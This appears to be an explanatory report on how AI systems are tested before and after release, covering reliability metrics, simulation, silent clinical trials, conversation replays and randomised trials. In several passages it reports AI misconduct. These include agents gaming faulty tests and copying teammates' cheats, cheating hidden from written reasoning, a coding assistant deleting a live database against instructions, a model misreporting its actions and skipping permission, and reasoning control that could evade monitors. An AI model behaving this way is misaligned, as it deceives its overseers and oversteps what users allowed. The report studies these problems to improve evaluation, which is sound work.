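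Testers look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that affects its actions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's analysis of a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of cheats that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating was declining. The run was not part of any production model, and it concerned cheating, not test recognition. But if training can teach a model to stop mentioning its cheating, it can presumably also teach a model to stop mentioning that it recognizes a test.

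Using real software, as the Gemini honeypots do, makes a test harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary work. It also limits what the testers can try, because they can't give the model a real chance to do serious damage.

### Average success and reliability

Most agent benchmarks report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what engineers in aviation or nuclear power mean by reliability. They cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They propose twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, and apply them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the 26 corrected τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files.

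| Aspect of reliability | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost | Low in all models; smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability | Most models coped well with failed tools and new formats, but many did worse when the wording changed |
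| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it was no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model check for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem |

An agent's consistency can be measured separately from its average success rate. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could each succeed 80% of the time but differ in consistency. If the first always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, its consistency is 1. If the second completes every task in four attempts out of five, its consistency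 is 0.36. Testing could show a company which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail at any of them. If a customer needed the same task done five times, the second agent would get all five right only about a third of the time.

*Calibration* is only one part of predictability. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

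They calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a broken rule by the average severity and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that does something disastrous in one task out of a hundred would still score 0.99, so they keep safety out of the overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate reason for concern.

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and the researchers tried only one way of connecting each model to its tools. Developers have also released stronger models since. Whatever the trend, measuring reliability separately is useful because two agents with the same average accuracy can pose very different risks.

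### Testing one agent and releasing many

Companies now use teams of agents that read and build on one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments to find out whether cheating spreads in such teams. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests that checked their code was wrong. Every correct solution failed that test, so an agent could pass it only by cheating. The agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

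Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each member's code and whether an automatic check had labelled it accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Extrapolating from agents tested alone would badly underestimate cheating in a team. If each agent in a team of 16 independently had a 7% chance of cheating, about one would cheat on average, and there would be a 69% chance that at least one did. If the automatic check accepts that agent's cheat and the others see it, most of them may copy it.

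Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record's "accepted" label acts as permission and its code shows other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the check accepted the cheat.

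Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no label marked the cheat as accepted. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is still unknown how often cheating starts and spreads among agents in public use.

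The single-agent result was also sensitive to wording. The team instructions said that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 4 of 68 (6%) who did not receive it and had an empty record. A tester could therefore have reported either rate, depending on which wording they happened to choose.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the zero-failure bound, 84 independent successes would still allow a cheating rate as high as about 3.5%. Most of the experiments used 14 problems six times each. If this one did too, and only the 14 problems count as independent trials, the limit is about 19%. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often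 than an OpenAI model did, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in another.

### Using tests to decide on release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own laboratory tests. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray (2026) quotes its explanation in the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

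OpenAI could justify cancelling without knowing how often these failures would happen among the public, because they had occurred in testing and become worse. A comparison with the previous model is also more dependable than an absolute score, since unrealistic tasks are likely to affect both models in similar ways. The weakness of this approach is that the previous model becomes the standard, regardless of how safe it was. If each new model is worse than the last by too little for the tests to detect, the decline can add up over several releases. OpenAI ran the tests itself, but the result went against its commercial interest, so it is easier to believe than a pass would have been.

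Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon gave a more favourable result. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks, and cheating and overreach by the model. Outside testers took part in the work on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The part on weapons also considers whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed. Google found that the model was automating some parts of AI research but did not significantly speed up the whole process.

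Neither the research finding nor the sabotage finding measures how often the model harms the public. Google would have to repeat the research assessment for a more capable successor, because the finding depends on what the model can't yet do. The sabotage finding depends on what the model refrained from doing in particular situations, so it applies to real use only to the extent that those situations resemble it.

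Passing tests like these is more like getting permission to start human trials of a drug than permission to sell it. It gives a developer reason to try that version of the model, with the same tools and similar instructions, in a more realistic setting where people can limit the damage. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot to real work. They would require more of agents that act alone. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it would be a poor choice to run a refund desk unsupervised.

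A passing test result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model evade monitors that read that reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. Developers therefore need to run new tests on models already in use as well as on new ones.

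## Simulation and silent trials

After laboratory tests, a developer can bring a system close to real use without letting it affect anyone. In a simulation, the system makes decisions in an artificial world. In a silent trial, it receives real inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. Chatbot developers also have a method that combines elements of both, in which a new model responds to real past conversations.

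### Simulated scenarios and rare events

Scenario testing starts from a particular situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Engineers find these situations in crash reports, recorded drives and their own lists of hazards. They vary the details, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, and run each version to see where the system begins to fail. A car might stop in time at 25 miles per hour but not at 30. Simulated collisions hurt nobody, so engineers can test situations too dangerous to stage. However, the number of versions grows quickly, and six details with ten possible values each give a million.

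A list of passed scenarios doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out how often each situation arises. Simulating random trips would give a failure rate, but nearly all of the trips would be uneventful. With *importance sampling*, the tester makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation than on the road, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to correct for the difference.

Let f(x) be the probability of trip x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulation. The tester runs n simulated trips and estimates the failure probability as

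p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/q(x) over all the trips that ended in failure.

The ratio f(x)/q(x) is the trip's weight. If the simulation makes a situation 1,000 times as common as it is in reality, each failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those trips. The true rate is 2 collisions per million trips. A tester who ran 100,000 ordinary simulated trips would have an 82% chance of seeing no collisions. Instead, the tester runs 10,000 trips and has a pedestrian step out in half of them. About 100 end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, which is 2 per million, with a margin of error of about 20% either way. Ordinary simulation would need around 50 million trips to be as precise.

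This precision applies only to the danger that the tester chose to exaggerate. Each of the other 5,000 trips has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure among them would add 200 per million to the estimate. Even if none of them fails, the zero-failure bound is still about 600 failures per million ordinary trips. The estimate also depends on knowing how often pedestrians step out. If they do so in one trip in 2,000, the true collision rate is five times higher than estimated.

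### How accurate is the simulator?

A simulated camera may produce clearer images in rain than a real one, and simulated pedestrians may be more careful than real people. Engineers look for such errors by repeating real tests inside the simulator. They might brake a car on a track, run the same manoeuvre in simulation and compare the stopping distances. For this check, they use track measurements that were not used to build the simulator. UN driving regulations require evidence of this kind from manufacturers that rely on simulation. However, a match on a dry track is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate on ice. Engineers also have very few real records of rare crashes, which are the events they most need to simulate.

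OpenAI faced a similar problem with coding agents, whose work can involve hundreds of steps that read or change files and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, therefore used a language model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. To test how realistic these were, they showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same work and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

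The test shows only that one judge could not find a difference. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. Simulating a system already in use is a stronger check, because the results can be compared with its real record. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself, the simulated rates of misconduct were similar to the real ones.

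### Running a silent trial

A silent trial tests a model under real conditions rather than in a simulation. In a hospital, engineers connect the model to live patient records and store its predictions where the staff treating those patients cannot see them. Before the trial starts, clinicians and developers agree on acceptance criteria, such as the share of cases the model must detect and the number of false alarms they will tolerate. Afterwards, they compare the predictions with the staff's decisions and the patients' outcomes.

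Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose software that controls when a hospital's AI tools may run. They would introduce it in stages, including a silent trial, and record delays, missing data, triggered safeguards and disagreements with clinicians. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds checks for bias between groups of patients and stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal.

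One silent trial tested a model that predicted which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. *The silent trial* reports that the model's AUC (area under the curve) fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' mix of ages, the proportions of left and right kidneys affected, and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. They needed new data because they had used the first set to repair the model, so it was no longer an independent test.

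A correct warning can look like a false alarm if a doctor acts in time. For example, a model may predict that a patient will get worse, and a doctor who has independently noticed the danger may prevent the decline. Clinicians therefore need to review at least a sample of the cases in which the prediction and the outcome differ.

Before switching on a system that meets the acceptance criteria, Xu and colleagues would also require named people to take responsibility, a procedure for reverting to the old system and a record of unresolved risks. Clinicians would then use the system in a prospective study while still making the final decisions.

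Hospitals have little guidance on silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes an international review that found these trials varied widely. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Research on medical AI after development is also limited. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases for such evidence and included only 18 studies. Silent evaluations were one of the five kinds of study they included.

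*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google's proposed framework, which divides a system's life into developing the base model, developing the product and monitoring after release. Silent trials come near the end of the second phase, alongside clinical pilots and staged release. In every phase, evaluators combine benchmarks with fixed answers, grading by a language model and review by human experts. They assess accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because a reply can be correct but dangerous, or correct and safe but too complicated for a patient to follow.

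The framework starts from "critical user journeys", the steps people take to reach a goal. The main danger for someone checking symptoms is that the system fails to point out a sign of an emergency, while for a doctor summarising notes it is a factual error in the record. The framework has no universal pass marks, so clinicians and developers set them for each product according to its risks. This is sensible for such varied products, but a company could choose a mark that its product will meet, unless it publishes the mark before the results. All but two of the paper's authors work for Google.

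### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, and the best-known independent test of it came only after it was in wide use. Many health systems use such tools without checking them on their own patients.

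In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) retrospectively tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

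The disagreement was partly about the endpoint. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic replied, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses by reducing false alarms. This doesn't address the AUC finding, because the AUC is calculated across all thresholds. Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

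Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. It still ranked patients well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. To compare the health systems, they set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

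| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert (out of 100) | Flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, so a result from one hospital is a poor guide to the settings another should use. The researchers suspect that the model is better at detecting infections that patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital. At every site, most of the visits the model flagged did not involve sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts.

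These figures also leave out some of the hardest cases. The new model can't reliably score a patient in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before it could. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

Ideally, both versions would have run silently, but the hospitals relied on sepsis alerts for patient care, so the new version sent alerts while the old one ran in the background. This may have made the new version look better, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted those orders. If doctors never treated a patient's sepsis, the study would have counted the patient as healthy and a correct alert as a false alarm. However, the number of sepsis cases stayed in line with earlier years, and the hospitals had changed only which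 version triggered the alerts, which is some evidence against this bias. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues used a similar idea to predict how often a new chatbot would misbehave. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and everything after it, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way to check the predictions.

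The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying information first. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so the predictions may not hold for those uses.

When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the rates predicted from the replays were off by a median factor of 1.5.

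However, a simpler forecast, which assumed that nothing would change from the previous model, did about as well overall. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that replays would beat it for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support this. Replays were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. They are therefore most useful when behaviour changes, though a developer can't know beforehand when that will happen. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecast before looking at the real results, but it included an improvement to the method that they had made after the model came out, so it was not quite a pre-release prediction.

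The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that any difference from the real record had to come from the replay system. They found that the replay system caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay system, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what the researchers think was the main fault. The researchers also established, though only in hindsight, that a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

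Real conversations also look less like tests. GPT-5.2 classed about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional tests.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing riskier conversations more often and correcting for that afterwards, which is importance sampling again. Choosing riskier conversations wouldn't reveal failures that depend on a new ability, because users of the old model had no reason to ask for it.

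Graders are also limited because they often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the method with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most associated with agents, probably because the old conversations are short and rarely involve tools. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to compare ordinary chatbots, but it would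 be poorly suited to judging agents.

### When people and conditions respond

In a replay, the conversation stops after the new model writes one reply, so the test can't show whether a user would misread the reply or act on it. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants using the models did much worse than the models alone, partly because of what happened over the rest of the conversation. A silent trial has the same gap. It can count a sepsis model's false alarms, but it can't show whether nurses would start to ignore them or doctors would give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

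Neither simulation nor a silent trial shows how the world would change once the system acts. Suppose self-driving software runs silently while a person drives, and the driver keeps going where the software would have braked. The recording shows only what followed the driver's choice, not how the car behind would have reacted to sudden braking. Engineers can simulate what would have happened next, but they have to assume how the driver behind would respond. In a hospital, a warning that leads to early treatment may prevent the illness it predicted. If developers later retrain the model on those records, it may learn to rate similar patients as low risk.

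*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials together with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if decisions had followed the AI's advice. One way to do this is to give more weight to patients whose doctors chose what the AI would have recommended. The estimate is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and nobody recorded how they looked, the drug will seem more harmful than it is. The paper treats both methods as ways to choose and improve a model before paying for a randomised trial.

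## Randomised trials of AI used by people

Off-policy evaluation is reliable only with complete records. A randomised trial avoids this limitation because its groups differ at the start only by chance, and investigators can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

A study of Goblins, an AI tutoring website for mathematics, shows why random assignment matters. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that a school district in Arizona introduced Goblins to 6,000 middle-school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. That is the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 54th. But the students who practised more may have been more motivated, and might have done just as well without Goblins. The organisation that commissioned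 the study hopes to settle the question with a randomised trial.

### Comparison groups and units of randomisation

The comparison group should do whatever people would do without the AI. Bean and colleagues needed such a group to find that chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition than people using their usual methods.

A comparison with usual practice can't always show what the AI itself contributes. If a school introduces an AI tutor together with new tablets and extra exercises, any of these could explain an improvement. To measure the tutor's own effect, investigators would have to give the comparison group the same tablets and exercises without the tutor.

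Investigators also choose what to randomise. Assigning individuals is simplest, but it works badly when the groups influence each other. A doctor who uses a diagnostic aid for half of her patients may learn from it and treat the other half differently, which would make the aid look less useful than it is. Investigators can avoid this by randomising whole clusters, such as doctors, classrooms or hospitals. They then need more people, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes and each extra one adds less information. If each cluster contains m people, the required number rises by a factor of

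1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters.

In a stepped rollout, or stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the AI, and investigators randomise the order in which sites adopt it. This suits a hospital group that intends to install a system everywhere but can't do it all at once. Since more sites have the AI at the end than at the beginning, investigators have to separate its effect from anything else that changed over time. A model update halfway through makes this harder, because the last sites to adopt the system will use only the new version.

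### Endpoints, blinding and pre-registration

The choice of endpoint can reverse a trial's conclusion. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent sudden death. The drugs did reduce irregular heartbeats, the surrogate endpoint, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which measured deaths, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Accuracy is a common surrogate for AI in medicine and can mislead similarly. A program that finds more tumours helps patients only if doctors act on its findings and earlier treatment does some good.

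Blinding keeps people from knowing who is in which group, so that their expectations don't affect the result. Drug trials use placebos for this, but people nearly always know whether they are using AI. Investigators can still hide group assignments from whoever measures the outcome, or choose an outcome that leaves little room for judgement, such as death.

Before the trial, investigators should publicly register its endpoint and their planned analysis. Otherwise they could measure many outcomes and report whichever looks best. If an AI system has no effect and investigators test ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect.

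They should also compare everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to the comparison, including people who never used what they were offered. Statisticians call this *intention-to-treat* analysis. Counting only the people who chose to use the AI would repeat the problem with the Goblins study.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 2% of patients come to harm under current practice, and a hospital wants to know whether an AI system reduces this to 1.5%. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

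n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Putting in 0.02 and 0.015 gives

n = 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800.

The trial therefore needs about 21,600 patients. On average, 216 would come to harm in the comparison group and 162 in the AI group.

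Rarer harms need larger trials. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 patients per group, assuming 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. A fall from 0.2% to 0.15% is the same proportional improvement, but detecting it would take about 110,000 patients per group. Randomising doctors instead of patients also raises the number, because outcomes for patients of the same doctor tend to be correlated. With 50 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.01, the 10,800 becomes about 16,100.

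Few trials are nearly this large. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) examined 8,532 AI trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, and found a median of 193 participants. A trial of that size with two equal groups and a harm rate of 2% would have about two cases of harm in each group. It might show that doctors work faster with AI, but it could hardly detect a change in harm.

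### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening, but breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could safely reduce their workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

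The main endpoint was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a better endpoint than the number of cancers found at screening, because a test can raise that number by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have made anyone ill.

AI saves radiologists' time in mammography screening, so it would be worth having even if it were only as good as double reading. The researchers therefore ran a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20% more interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95%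 confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this result as 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). The count is accurate, but the confidence interval includes 1, so chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that AI support saves work is stronger, because it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without raising the rate of false alarms.

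AI-supported screening also found 29% more cancers. It caught 80.5% of the cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% for double reading. These percentages and the interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the other 65 or so, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused illness. Interval cancers are also a surrogate endpoint, because screening is meant to prevent deaths.

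The comparison with double reading limits where the result applies. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American trial would need a different comparison group.

### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Programmers seemed easy for AI to help, because models did well on coding benchmarks and, in one earlier experiment, AI reduced the time developers took to write a simple web server by 56%. Field experiments had found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and the number of changes submitted. These measures are poor proxies for productivity, because AI can increase them by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces.

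Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured time instead. They ran their trial for METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, which helped such a small group produce a usable result. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, using AI could not change what counted as a task and so inflate the result. The projects' usual reviewers checked the code, and the developers reported how long each task took, including corrections after review.

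The developers completed 246 tasks. When they could use AI, mostly a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues studied 143 hours of screen recordings and found evidence for five of 20 possible explanations for the result. Many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting, so the result may not apply to beginners or to people starting a new program. Developers also knew when they were using AI and timed themselves, although expecting AI to help should have biased their reports in its favour.

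METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original study finished tasks 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part.

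Random assignment makes the comparison fair only among the people and tasks that enter a trial and stay in it. Here the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial is a reason to distrust what respondents report. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically estimated that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their speed. Coding tools have improved greatly since that trial, so its 19% figure is no guide to their effect today. The gap between perceived and measured speed could persist even if both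 have risen.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 seem to have reached different conclusions. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built mathematics lessons around Google's Gemini chatbot. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that accompanies Khan Academy's online exercises, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee and reported the trial in *One Click Away*. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a GPT-4o-based tutor at the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. According to Barshay, the university's provost had asked for a trial before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

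| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomisation | 48 classrooms in 12 schools | 53 grades in 18 schools | 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tutor |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Endpoint | Mathematics test written by an outside firm | Mathematics test the district already used | Final course grade |
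| Effect of assignment to the tutor | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD within the same course; −0.29 SD across all courses |
| Use | 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours | The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students used it at all |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired Oxford MeasurEd, which scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Teachers in both groups received the same training.

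In the trial, students used Gemini in pairs on tablets or computers, and teachers set the goals and led a discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI consider the teachers' part essential, so the result doesn't show that students would gain as much from Gemini alone.

The students in Tennessee gained about as much as would be expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo, but the median student asked it for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages students sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and most were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial had no third group using Khan Academy alone, so it could not isolate Khanmigo's contribution.

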